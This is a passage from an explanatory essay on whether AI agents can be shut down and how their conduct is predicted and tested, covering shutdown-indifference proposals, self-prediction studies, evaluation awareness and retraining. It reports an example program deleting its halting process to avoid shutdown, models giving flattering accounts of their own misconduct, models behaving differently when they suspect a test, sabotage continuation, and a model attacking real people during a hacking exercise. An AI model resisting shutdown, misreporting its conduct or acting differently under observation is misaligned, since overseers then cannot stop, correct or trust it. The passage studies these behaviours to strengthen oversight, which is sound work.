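It also leaves the server program's mistake in place. The reward is calculated as though the agent will refuse updates anyway, so losing the channel for updates doesn't lower it. An action that helps slightly with the task and happens to break the channel earns more reward than one that leaves the channel intact. Hudson acknowledges that actions may prevent shutdown as a side effect and suggests combining the transformation with incentives to act conservatively.

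### Ignoring the chance of shutdown

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between possible lives of the same length. The agent has no preference between lives of different lengths and chooses between them at random. Under some further conditions, such an agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. It acts as if it were certain that it could not affect its chance of being shut down.

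Suppose an agent will get a reward of 10 if people switch it off after an hour and 20 if they let it work for two. Blocking the switch would reduce its reward by 1, leaving 9 or 19. An ordinary agent that expected an early shutdown would block the switch, because 19 is more than 10. Thornley's agent compares only outcomes with the same shutdown time, 9 with 10 and 19 with 20, so it does not block the switch. This holds even if the agent cares about something useless, such as making paperclips, so its designers need not predict that it will respect their wishes.

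One worry is that others could exploit the gaps in such an agent's preferences through a series of trades that leaves it paying for something it could have had for free. Thornley replies that the agent can make a plan and stick to it, like McClennen's resolute chooser. The proposal therefore relies on one prediction about the agent's later conduct: that it will keep to its plans.

Hudson objects that the agent treats surviving a shutdown command as guaranteed even when the chance is tiny. Thorstad objects that the agent gives up too much useful work, because longer runs often allow more of it but the agent still chooses between run lengths at random. If a short run collects 1 coin and a long run collects 100, an agent that picks each half the time averages 50.5 coins instead of 100.

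An agent that ignores the chance of shutdown also has no reason to spend resources on a working shutdown button. Thornley defines the shutdown problem as designing agents that shut down when someone presses a button, don't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursue goals competently. This definition doesn't require an agent to repair a broken button.

### How far agents are likely to resist

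This work matters more because an earlier theorem of Thornley's suggests that capable agents are unlikely to accept shutdown by default. The theorem assumes that an agent predicts its own later choices and works backwards from them. If such an agent prefers what it predicts will happen with the shutdown button unpressed, it will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed.

Thorstad points out that nobody in this model has asked the agent to shut down. A dog may prefer to eat something disgusting and still drop it when its owner says so. A request is also evidence that carrying on would be harmful, so it may change what the agent predicts. An agent that learns from requests, or cares about respecting them, may prefer to shut down once it receives one. The conclusion that agents would resist shutdown even when carrying on would lead to catastrophe depends on assuming that they are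 badly confused about human wishes or largely indifferent to them. Thorstad argues that nobody has adequately defended that assumption.

The criticism weakens the case for predicting that an agent will resist shutdown, but it does not justify relying on the agent to obey. The server program may have exactly the preferences Thorstad describes. It correctly predicts that it would stop at once if asked, so it deletes the halting process before anyone asks.

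### The price of assuming the worst

A stricter rule would count a state as correctable only if people could still shut the agent down whatever it did from then on. Under this rule, the server program's own good conduct could not justify the deletion. But the rule is very restrictive, because it counts every way the agent could prevent shutdown, however unlikely the agent is to use it. An agent fails if it can copy itself to a machine outside its operators' control or edit the code that handles shutdown. It also fails if it could talk an operator out of shutting it down, and barring an assistant from talking to its operators to prevent this would leave it of little use to them.

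Requiring approval for every action closes some of these routes, but if an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and each needs a minute's review, the reviews take nearly 17 hours. In the off-switch game, a perfect veto was worth 6 when the action had a 30% chance of being harmful, but it would be worth only 0.2 if that chance were 1%. If each review reduces the payoff by 0.5, review is worthwhile only in the first case, but a rule that assumes the worst requires it in both.

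Shutting an agent down must also be harmless at any time. Soares and colleagues ask whether an agent in the middle of a construction project should stop its heavy machinery at once, which might endanger people nearby, or keep part of itself running for hours or days to make the site safe. If the agent behaves as badly as it can, it might start such work so that nobody dares to stop it. The operators would have to keep it away from that work or have another controller ready to take over.

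A time limit makes the rule easier to satisfy. If the operators test the switch every hour and can repair it, they only need to know that nothing the agent can do within an hour would both disable the switch and prevent the repair. For the server program, they could protect the halting process from tampering as they would a shield, by running it on separate hardware. The company would give up the freed memory, worth 1 in the example, but would no longer need to estimate $q$.

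## Testing predictions of a language model's conduct

If the company leaves the halting process within the server program's reach, someone has to estimate $q$, the probability that the program fails to stop when asked. The easiest method is to ask the program whether it would stop. A slower one is to run it in many test situations and count the failures. Researchers have tried both on present-day language models and found that the models' own answers are poor evidence.

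### Asking a model what it would do

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how nine language models from six laboratories behaved in nine public tests and asked the models to predict the results. The behaviors tested included demographic bias, lying under pressure, cheating for points, breaking an airline's booking rules and blackmail.

Each test has several conditions, and a rate is measured for each condition. The sycophancy test measures a model's tendency to agree with users who are wrong, and its conditions are exam subjects. For each subject, the model answers 20 multiple-choice questions and the user insists on a different answer to each. The rate is the share of correct answers that the model gives up.

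The main score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates across conditions. It is 1 if the two rise and fall exactly together, and near 0 if the predictions don't help distinguish high-rate conditions from low-rate ones. Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would never give up a correct answer in any subject. This prediction scores 0 because it is the same for every subject and so doesn't identify which are riskier.

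Correlation ignores the overall level of the rates, so predictions of 1%, 2% and 3% correlate perfectly with true rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. Blandfort and Pawar also measured whether predictions were too high or too low. Chance limits the correlation too, because a sample of 20 questions will typically miss a true rate of 30% by about 10 percentage points. The researchers therefore estimated the highest correlation that a perfect predictor could reach in each case, and left out cases where the measured rates were too noisy or never varied.

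| Who made the prediction, and about whom | Information | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | A description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, about AI agents in general | The same description | 0.16 |
| The model, about itself | Its own measured rates in other conditions | 0.19 |
| Another model (Claude Sonnet 4), about the first | The same rates | 0.28 |
| The model, about itself | The exact test questions | 0.24 |
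| The model, about AI agents in general | The exact test questions | 0.28 |
| The other models, each about itself | The exact test questions | 0.35 |
| Nobody: the average of other models' measured rates | None about this model | 0.53 |

More information helped, but asking the model about itself did not. With the exact questions, asking about AI agents in general did slightly better than asking the model about itself, but the difference could be chance. The other models' answers appear even better, although averaging several answers also cancels some random errors. A comparison without averaging gave a similar result, with each model's answers correlating 0.27 with its own behaviour and 0.25 with the behaviour of other models.

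These results would mean little if all the models behaved alike, since there would then be nothing specific to know. Blandfort and Pawar estimated the model-specific share of the measurable variation as

$$1 - \left(\frac{r_{\text{pool}}}{c}\right)^2,$$

where $r_{\text{pool}}$ is the correlation between a model's rates and the other models' average, and $c$ is the best correlation a perfect predictor could reach. The share was about 4% for exam accuracy, because the models found the same subjects hard. It was about 97% for breaking the airline's rules, yet even there the models' predictions from the exact opening of each conversation reached only 0.11. That figure is rough, since each model had only seven conditions to predict. A model might also fail because it cannot foresee how a long conversation will go, even if it knows its own tendencies.

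Models give more flattering answers when a question names them. On the six tests where a high rate is harmful, models that saw only a description put their own rates 15 percentage points lower than those of AI agents in general. Explaining what the misconduct involved could make the answers even more flattering. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at first predicted it would cheat for points 75% of the time, but predicted 0% once the question explained that cheating meant picking a wrong answer. An operator who asks the server program whether it would ignore a request to stop should therefore expect an estimate of $q$ that is too low.

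### Larger models and trained self-prediction

Larger models were not clearly better at predicting their own behaviour. On the four tests that allowed a fair comparison, the self-reports of three frontier models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) scored only 0.02 higher than those of smaller models. The 95% interval runs from −0.12 to 0.17, so there could still be a modest improvement. But the frontier models predicted the smaller models' behaviour about as well as their own, which suggests that any improvement comes from predicting AI assistants better in general.

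Blandfort and Pawar then trained four models on records of their own behaviour. The models learned to predict their "acquiescence gap", which is how much more often a model endorses a behaviour when the endorsing answer is "yes" than when it is "no". On kinds of question left out of training, the correlation between predicted and actual gaps rose from 0.46 to 0.93 for Llama and from 0.76 to 0.95 for Gemma.

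But the training also changed the gaps, by an average of 27 percentage points for Llama and 5 for Gemma. The record described each model before training, so a model that learned it perfectly could still be wrong about its current behaviour. Measuring the new behaviour and training on it might change the behaviour again. The robot on the railway crossing had the same problem, since its critic and its policy each depended on the other. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the trained Llama's predictions partly describe its behaviour before training, but the predictions matched its new behaviour better than its old. Their conclusion better fits another model, Qwen2.5-72B, whose predictions matched its old behaviour (0.95) more closely than its new behaviour (0.85).

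### Why other studies found self-knowledge

In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues reported that language models can learn about themselves by introspection. They trained models to predict some property of their own response to a single prompt. A model predicted this property of its own responses better than a second model trained on the same record of the first model's behaviour.

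Blandfort and Pawar repeated this kind of training and found the same improvement. Llama's accuracy on single prompts rose from 45.8% to 73.6%. Always guessing the most common answer would have scored 43.2%. Its self-reports about rates hardly changed, with the average correlation moving from 0.18 to 0.19. They suggest that a network processing a prompt already contains information about the answer it would give, and training only has to connect that information to the prediction. A rate across many situations, such as the server program's $q$, is not present in the processing of any one prompt. This explanation would account for both results, but they have not checked it by looking inside a network.

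In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of a marked tendency, such as taking risks or writing insecure code. The examples never described the tendency, but the trained models could. Such training makes a model unlike the average AI assistant, so a generic description would be wrong and a correct one is evidence of self-knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar instead mostly tested models with ordinary training, and asked how their behaviour varied between conditions. A model could correctly report that it takes unusual risks and still be unable to identify the conditions in which it takes them.

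Smolin and Wilder (2026) found in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* that models can be highly predictable to an outside observer. They gave each model 500 cases in each of three fields: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. They asked 16 questions about each case, some about how likely something was and others about what to do. They inferred a single number, the model's degree of belief, from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of answers correctly 80% to 95% of the time, but weaker models were much less predictable.

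The belief in this study is about a patient or a player, and the observer learns it from the model's other answers to the same case. Those answers give the observer far more information than a description of the situation would. High predictability of this kind also doesn't show that a belief is specific to one model, because several capable models may rank the same patients as high-risk. So an assessor may be able to predict what a model will decide about a patient whose risk it has just estimated, and still learn nothing useful by asking how often it lies.

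### Foreseeing success and failure

An agent's safety can also depend on whether it knows its limits, for example when it starts to move a database and cannot finish. To predict its success, a model has to judge both what its answer will be and whether that answer will be right. In Blandfort and Pawar's test of exam accuracy, models that saw only a description could hardly predict which subjects they would do well in (0.06). They did better when they saw the exact questions (0.43), but overestimated their accuracy by an average of 7 percentage points. The other models' measured accuracy predicted a model's results much better (0.83).

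An operator can therefore learn more about which exam questions a model will get wrong by looking at where similar models fail than by asking the model. But an exam question needs only one answer. An agent predicting its own conduct over hours of work also has to foresee obstacles, which is probably harder.

### What a model can do and what it does

Developers test a model from outside in two ways. A *capability evaluation* measures what the model can do when it tries, such as finding a flaw in a program. A model that can't design a new weapon won't do so however badly it behaves, so a capability result can support a worst-conduct judgement. A *propensity evaluation* samples the model's own conduct when it has a choice. For example, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested whether models would continue an act of sabotage already under way. Claude Mythos Preview actively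 continued 7% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 did so 3% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.7 never did.

Developers publish such results in "system cards" when they release a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 bases its conclusions about weapons and about automating AI research on the model's capabilities. Anthropic judges, with some uncertainty, that the model cannot replace the rare experts needed for a novel biological or chemical weapon. It rates the risk from automated research as low because the model is much less capable than Anthropic's human researchers. Conduct matters more in the assessment of alignment, where Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low" because of recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

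Judging a model safe because its abilities are limited gets harder to justify as models improve. In June, the nonprofit AI evaluator METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still thought the model probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks. The nonprofit also agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

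When a developer can no longer rule out harm by showing that a model lacks the capability to cause it, the safety case has to rely more on the model's conduct and on safeguards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes such an argument about misalignment, meaning conduct that conflicts with what the developer intended. It first claims that the models probably have no strong hidden abilities. It then claims that severe and widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the resulting harm.

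Anthropic supports "very unlikely" with four weaker claims about its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training of its current models and their behaviour in tests. The claims' combined strength depends on how independent they are. For instance, if models have become better at recognising tests, both the record of earlier models and the latest results could look too good. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could check its reasoning but not the models.

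### When a model suspects a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, warns that a model capable of both evaluation awareness and deception could appear harmless in tests and behave differently after release. A model may also deliberately do badly on a capability test, but it cannot fake an ability it lacks, so a success is still good evidence of that ability. Good behaviour in a propensity test is less reliable evidence, because a model could behave well only because it is being tested.

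UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The model did not necessarily believe it was being evaluated in those cases, and it might have behaved the same way without the suspicion. But testers had very few cases in which to observe it without that suspicion.

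Anthropic also looked for suspicion in the model's internal activity. cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that, according to the system card for Mythos 5.2, awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no indication of whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. Without this information, readers cannot tell how much to correct the other results. One remedy, recommended by Apollo Research, is to give outside evaluators access to a model's internals. They could then suppress its internal signs of suspicion during a test and see whether its behaviour changes.

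A model that suspects its situation is simulated does not always behave better. In July 2026, UK AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with real internet access, and the model tried to attack people unconnected to the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. So a correct answer about the consequences of an act did not predict that the model would refrain from it. The researchers advise testers to treat misconduct as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

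### Checking a prediction

To check the prediction that the server program ignores at most one stop request in 1,000, its operators should first write down what counts as ignoring a request and which situations the prediction covers, such as requests during a backup or after a fault. They should then set aside whole kinds of situation and not look at the results from these until the prediction is final.

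Blandfort and Pawar set aside some of their data while developing their methods, which saved them from a mistake. In the data they used for development, models seemed to predict their own behaviour better than other models' on two tests, by 0.21 and 0.17. In the data they had set aside, the differences were −0.11 and 0.03.

The operators also need a baseline from other models. Blandfort and Pawar found that the average of other models' measured rates missed a model's true rates by 18 percentage points, while the model's own reports missed them by 25. If a prediction about the server program does no better than the average of similar programs on the held-out situations, it contains no useful information specific to this program. The baseline cannot replace direct tests, because on the airline's rules the other models' average was useless, with a correlation of −0.09.

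The $3/n$ rule for simulated runs gives the number of trials needed. After 3,000 independent trials without a failure, the operators can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1% in situations like those tested. A program that fails with probability $p$ gets through $n$ trials without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when $n$ is about $3/p$. "95% confidence" therefore means that a program with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing. About 300 trials would be enough to show that $q$ is below 1%, the level at which deleting the halting process stopped being worthwhile.

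A good program can easily fail such a test. If its true failure rate is 0.05%, half the permitted rate, it has a 78% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 trials. The operators could decide in advance to allow one failure, but they would then need about 4,740 trials. Adding trials after a failure until the result looks acceptable would give a bad program extra chances to pass. Even a true failure rate of 0.1% may be too high. At that rate, a program that receives 10,000 stop requests a day would ignore about ten of them.

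Several things can make 3,000 trials worth much less than they seem:

- **Repetition.** If the operators run 30 situations 100 times each, and the program nearly always does the same thing in the same situation, they have in effect only 30 trials. These show only that fewer than about 9.5% of such situations lead to failure.
- **Missed failures.** UK AISI treats its counts of cheating by models as lower bounds, because its automatic monitor may overlook some attempts. If a monitor catches 80% of failures, 3,000 trials with none detected put the bound at 0.125%.
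- **Suspicion.** If the program suspects a test in 96% of trials and always behaves well when it does, only the other 120 trials are informative. The bound on its failure rate when it suspects nothing is then about 2.5%.

The choice of situations can matter more than any of these. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs of the hacking exercise (21%, with a 95% interval from about 11% to 35%). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a much wider search for cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests found three incidents, or one in 47,000. A later search of about 481 million transcripts of many kinds found four, or one in 120 million. The searches covered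 several models, so the rates are not strictly comparable, but most of the difference probably comes from the share of transcripts that gave a model any opportunity to do harm. Adding harmless conversations to a test lowers the measured rate without making the model safer.

Imitating the dangerous situations does not reliably solve this. Blandfort and Pawar had a language model write new scenarios resembling those in each test, and measured how the models behaved in them. The results had a correlation of only 0.14 with behaviour in the original tests. For the blackmail test and others like it, scenarios written from a short description predicted behaviour fairly well (a correlation of 0.56), while those written from the full original prompts predicted it less well (0.27). The scenarios written from full prompts copied the format of the originals but seldom recreated the pressure that led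 models to misbehave.

Vojta argues on the forum LessWrong that the situations that matter most are also too expensive to stage. To test whether an agent would seize control of a data centre, for example, testers would have to give it a real opportunity or a fake one that it could not detect. Vojta suggests testing on scenarios that could have been real, along with monitoring and limits on what the AI can find out, but does not expect these to solve the problem. The operators of the server program can test it more easily, because they can send it real stop requests during its normal work, when it has no reason to suspect a test. But they would have to repeat the trials for each new version, and would still learn little about the rare faults that make a stop request urgent.

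## New situations and retraining

A test result describes one version of an agent in one set of situations. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations an agent was trained or tested in and those it now encounters. It can raise the agent's failure rate even if the agent has not changed.

Suppose the server program ignores 2% of the stop requests that arrive during a backup and obeys all the others. If 5% of requests arrive during backups, it ignores 0.1% of all requests. The company then moves to a larger data centre, where backups run for most of the day and 60% of requests arrive during them. The program now ignores 1.2% of requests. Deleting the halting process was worthwhile only if the program ignored less than 1%, so it has become a mistake. Operators could have worked this out before the move if they had recorded the rate for backups separately, but not from the overall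 rate alone.

### Small errors over many steps

A longer task is also a new situation. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of failing at each step, independently of the other steps, its chance of failing at least once in 1,000 steps is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%. According to *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025), if an agent gets each step right with probability $p$ and never corrects a mistake, its chance of making no mistakes falls to $s$ after about $\ln s / \ln p$ steps. With $p = 0.999$, that chance stays above 99% for only 10 steps and falls to 50% after about 693.

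The share of runs that contain a failure depends on whether failures at different steps are independent. If runs are 1,000 steps long and 0.1% of steps fail on average, that share could be anywhere from 0.1%, if the failing runs fail at every step, to 100%, if every run contains exactly one failure. An assessor therefore has to test whole runs as well as single steps.

Sinha and colleagues found that the steps were not independent. They gave language models a list of words with a number for each. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Most models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But when they had to answer without written reasoning, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones, a chosen share of which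 were wrong. The larger that share, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned in writing before answering did not.

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that inserting blocks of text into a long task damaged a counter the model kept from step to step far more than it damaged the work within each step. Someone who tested only single steps would have missed most of the harm.

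### Errors that lead to unfamiliar states

Errors can also build up because they lead an agent into unfamiliar situations. A car trained on recordings of a careful driver mostly sees the middle of the lane. If it drifts towards the kerb, it reaches a position the recordings seldom show, so it is more likely to make another mistake. Ross and Bagnell proved in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010) that the total loss from such mistakes can grow with the square of the number of steps in the task.

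Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the imitator chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the states that the *expert* visits. Let $J$ be the expected total cost of a run of $T$ steps, where each step costs at most 1. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the result as

$$J(\pi_{\text{imitator}}) \le J(\pi_{\text{expert}}) + T^2\varepsilon.$$

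*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short explanation. In the worst case, the imitator never gets back on course. Its first mistake comes at step $t$ with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$, and it then loses that step and all the later ones, $T-t+1$ in total. Adding up these losses gives roughly $T^2\varepsilon/2$ as long as $T\varepsilon$ is small. With $\varepsilon = 0.1\%$, the difference between recovering and not recovering is large:

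| Steps | Expected steps lost if the imitator recovers at once | Expected steps lost if it never recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.055 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 |

Ross and colleagues reduce the problem with a method called DAgger. The learner drives, the expert marks the right action in every state the learner reached, and the learner retrains on all the data collected so far. If $\varepsilon$ is now measured on the states the *learner* visits, the extra cost is at most $uT\varepsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. $u$ is small where the expert could recover within a few steps, but it can be as large as $T$ where one wrong action ruins the rest of the run, and the quadratic growth then returns. An assessor can likewise measure errors in the states the agent reaches by itself and check whether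 a competent controller could recover from them.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) later proved, in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, that the reward lost with a given number of recordings need grow only in proportion to the horizon, rather than quadratically. Their proof requires a deterministic expert whom the learner could in principle copy exactly, and a learner that uses the same parameters at every step. Training must also use the logarithmic loss, which heavily penalises giving the expert's action a low probability. In their tests on a simulated walking robot, the share of the total reward lost did not increase as the runs got longer.

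Imitation errors can be much worse when actions are continuous, such as steering angles. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that the errors of a smooth, deterministic imitator can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in a system where small disturbances die out by themselves. The expert's recordings may fit two different systems, and an imitator that copies the expert closely will destabilise one of them. In a simulation of such a system, applying no control ended with smaller errors than any of the learned policies. The errors grew more slowly when the imitator chose several actions at a time and carried them out without observing the system in between.

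### When the model of the world is wrong

A judgement based on the best or worst possible conduct still holds after any change of policy, but it relies on a list of actions, bounds on the disturbance and a list of failures, any of which can be wrong. In the corridor beside the staircase, an interlock made cells 3, 4 and 5 safe whatever the robot did. Any one of three small changes to the corridor or the robot would make that judgement false.

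The first is a *missing action*. Suppose an update gives the robot a gear that moves it two cells in one step. The interlock does not restrict the robot in cell 5, because no single-cell move from there was dangerous. The robot can now drive from cell 5 to cell 3 and slide into cell 2, where no policy can guarantee its safety. A missing action can make a worst-conduct judgement too lenient, but it can only make a best-conduct judgement too strict. An action that is on the list but no longer works, such as braking with worn brakes, has the opposite effect.

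The four break-ins that Anthropic found in its transcripts began with an action the tests were not supposed to allow, which was connecting to the internet. In cybersecurity tests by one outside partner, Claude models were supposed to be working in a simulation without internet access, and the instructions told them so, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic's first search also missed a set of tests that turned out to have internet access, so the list of tests with that access was incomplete too.

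A *stronger disturbance* can be just as damaging. Suppose a cleaner waxes the corridor, so the robot can slide two cells from anywhere. Even if it always moves away from the stairs, it can go from cell 5 to 3, then to 2, 1 and 0. The largest safe set shrinks from three cells to none, and the best possible conduct keeps the robot off the stairs for only three steps.

The last case is an *unlisted harm*. Suppose there is a fire exit at cell 5, and a robot standing there blocks it. If blocking the exit were a listed failure, the robot could still stay safe in cells 3 and 4. Because it isn't listed, the interlock allows the robot to enter cell 5, and a fallback that retreats to the wall sends it there. Comparing predicted and observed states can expose a stronger disturbance, but it would not detect the blocked exit, because the robot goes exactly where the model predicts.

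### Whether accepting shutdown survives a small change

In *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) study how large a change has to be before it matters for agents that do not resist shutdown. They represent shutdown as a set of states that the agent cannot leave, and ask whether an agent that reaches those states in one environment still reaches them in a similar one.

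To say how similar two environments are, they start with the distance between a state $s_1$ in one and a state $s_2$ in the other:

$$d(s_1,s_2) = \max_a \Big\{ c_R\,\big|r_1(s_1,a) - r_2(s_2,a)\big| + c_T\, W_d\big(P_1(s_1,a),\,P_2(s_2,a)\big) \Big\}.$$

Here $r$ is the reward for an action, $P$ gives the probabilities of the next states, and the weights $c_R$ and $c_T$ add up to 1. $W_d$ is the Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to turn one set of probabilities into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance $d$ it moves. The distance $d$, called a *bisimulation metric*, is defined recursively, so two states are close only if they offer similar rewards and lead to states that are themselves close. To compare whole environments, Gunter and colleagues pair each state in either environment with the nearest state in the other and take the largest of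 these distances, called the Hausdorff distance.

Their first theorem concerns capable agents that pursue a known reward. Suppose every policy whose value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible reaches shutdown within $N$ steps on average. Then there is a distance $\delta$ such that, in any environment less than $\delta$ from the original, every policy within $\varepsilon/2$ of the best reaches shutdown within $N+1$ steps on average. The theorem also requires that no other state in the new environment lie within $\sqrt{\delta}$ of a shutdown state. Under these conditions, an agent may retrain without losing the guarantee, provided it stays close to optimal for the same reward.

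Without that condition, an arbitrarily small change can break the guarantee. Suppose a technician redirects the server program's stop command to a standby mode. In standby the program does nothing, as in a real shutdown, except that it can take one action that wakes it with a small probability $w$ and earns a reward of $w$. With rewards between 0 and 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and the weights that Gunter and colleagues use for this case, the distance between standby and shutdown is at most $10w$, which can be made as small as one likes by reducing $w$. But a program that gains anything by working will keep trying to wake up. With $w = 0.001$, the distance is at most 0.01, yet the program will be running again after about 1,000 steps on average.

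Gunter and colleagues call this "playing dead", after digital organisms that did something similar in evolution experiments. The agent doesn't have to be cunning for this to happen. In their construction every route to shutdown now leads to standby, so no policy can reach real shutdown. An engineer who wants to use the theorem should look for states that resemble shutdown but that the agent can leave.

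The second theorem concerns a fixed policy, such as a language model. The states are the model's internal representations of its input, together with facts about the world that it cannot see, and the actions are the pieces of text it can produce. The size of a change is now

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,|S|\,b\,\lVert \delta S\rVert_1 + \lVert \delta T\rVert_1,$$

where $|S|$ is the number of states, $\lVert\delta S\rVert_1$ is the total distance by which the representations move, $\lVert\delta T\rVert_1$ is the total change in the transition probabilities, and $b$ limits how fast the model's output can change as its input does. For small enough changes, the probability of eventual shutdown falls by less than the size of the change multiplied by

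$$\frac{1}{1-\lambda}\left(1 + \frac{1}{1-\lambda}\right)|S_{\text{safe}}|.$$

$|S_{\text{safe}}|$ is the number of shutdown states, and $\lambda$ is the largest eigenvalue of the transition matrix for the states from which shutdown is still possible. $\lambda$ is close to 1 if the agent tends to spend a long time in those states. With $\lambda = 0.99$ and one shutdown state, the multiplier is 10,100, so a total change of one in a million could lower the probability of shutdown by one percentage point. The probability can *rise* abruptly, however, because adding a tiny chance of shutdown to every step makes eventual shutdown certain.

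That last case also shows that the theorems' notion of safety requires little. An agent with a one-in-a-million chance of shutting down at each step counts as safe, and so does an agent that resists for a while and does harm before it stops. Gunter and colleagues accept both criticisms, and say that the changes their theorems permit may be too small to be useful. A more capable model's representations of tests and real use may also be further apart, which would weaken the bound, though developers can at least measure the distance between them.

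### How an estimate goes out of date

Retraining changes the policy itself. Developers may want to improve one behaviour, but the parameters they adjust also affect others. If the old server program passed 3,000 trials, those results are evidence about the new version only to the extent that the two behave alike.

Operators can measure how much retraining changed an AI's behavior by replaying the old runs and comparing the probabilities that each version gives to each action. Let $\eta$ be half the sum of the absolute differences, averaged over the states in those runs. Over $T$ steps in the same situations, the two versions' probabilities of failure differ by at most $T\eta$. If $\eta$ is 0.01%, the probability of failure could rise by up to 10 percentage points over 1,000 steps. For language models the bound is often useless, because it treats every change of wording as a possible failure.

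An estimate can already be out of date when a model is released. METR (2026) based its observations about Claude Mythos 5.2's research abilities on an early snapshot and dated them 23 September, nearly seven weeks before the model's release.

Comparing each version only with the last one lets small losses accumulate. If the operators accept any update that raises $q$, the probability of ignoring a stop request, by less than 0.1 percentage points, ten updates can raise it by almost a full point. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes the alignment risk update in that model's system card as a "delta", a change from an earlier assessment. Any mistake in the earlier assessment carries over into the update, so developers also need a fixed limit.

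### Updates inside a certified region

Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SAFEADAPT*, restrict retraining in advance so that it cannot destroy a safety property the agent already has. Their method starts with a policy that is safe on an old task and adapts it to a new one:

1. List every state of the old task in which some action could lead to failure at the next step, along with the safe actions there.
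2. Find an interval around each of the network's parameters, as wide as possible, such that every combination of values within the intervals gives a safe policy on the old task.
3. Train on the new task in the usual way, but after every update move any parameter that has left its interval back to the nearest end.

The second step uses interval arithmetic to bound the network's outputs for all permitted parameter values at once. In each listed state, the safe actions must have a combined probability above $M/(1+M)$, where $M$ is the largest number of safe actions in any of these states. If $M$ is 2, the threshold is two thirds, so at least one safe action has a probability above one third and every unsafe action has a probability below one third. The most probable action is therefore safe. The certificate covers the worst policy that retraining can produce, which is far easier than covering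 the worst policy the agent could run.

One experiment used Frozen Lake, a game in which an agent tries to cross a 16-square grid without falling into holes. In the new task, the holes were in different places. Anisimov and colleagues compared their method with ordinary retraining and with elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to parameters that mattered for the old task. Their figures are averages over ten training runs.

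| Policy | Listed states with a safe action, old task | Safe runs, old task | Reward, old task | Reward, new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Ordinary retraining | 88% | 10% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 94% | 60% | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.90 | 1.00 |

Ordinary retraining left 88% of the listed states safe, but the agent's usual route passed through the unsafe ones. Ordinary retraining also made some states unsafe in a second game, where the agent collects apples and some are poisonous. The agent never reached those states on the old task, so the certificate made no difference to the outcome there. On larger lakes of up to 64 squares, SafeAdapt kept the old task perfectly safe and did slightly worse on the new one.

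The certificate does not cover the new task, so the agent could avoid all the old holes and fall into a new one. The certificate also requires a finite list of states and an agent that always takes its most probable action. An agent that picks actions at random according to their probabilities, as language models usually do, could take an unsafe action nearly a third of the time when $M$ is 2. Interval bounds become looser as networks get deeper, which shrinks the permitted region. This region is not guaranteed to contain a good policy for the new task.

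### From Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2

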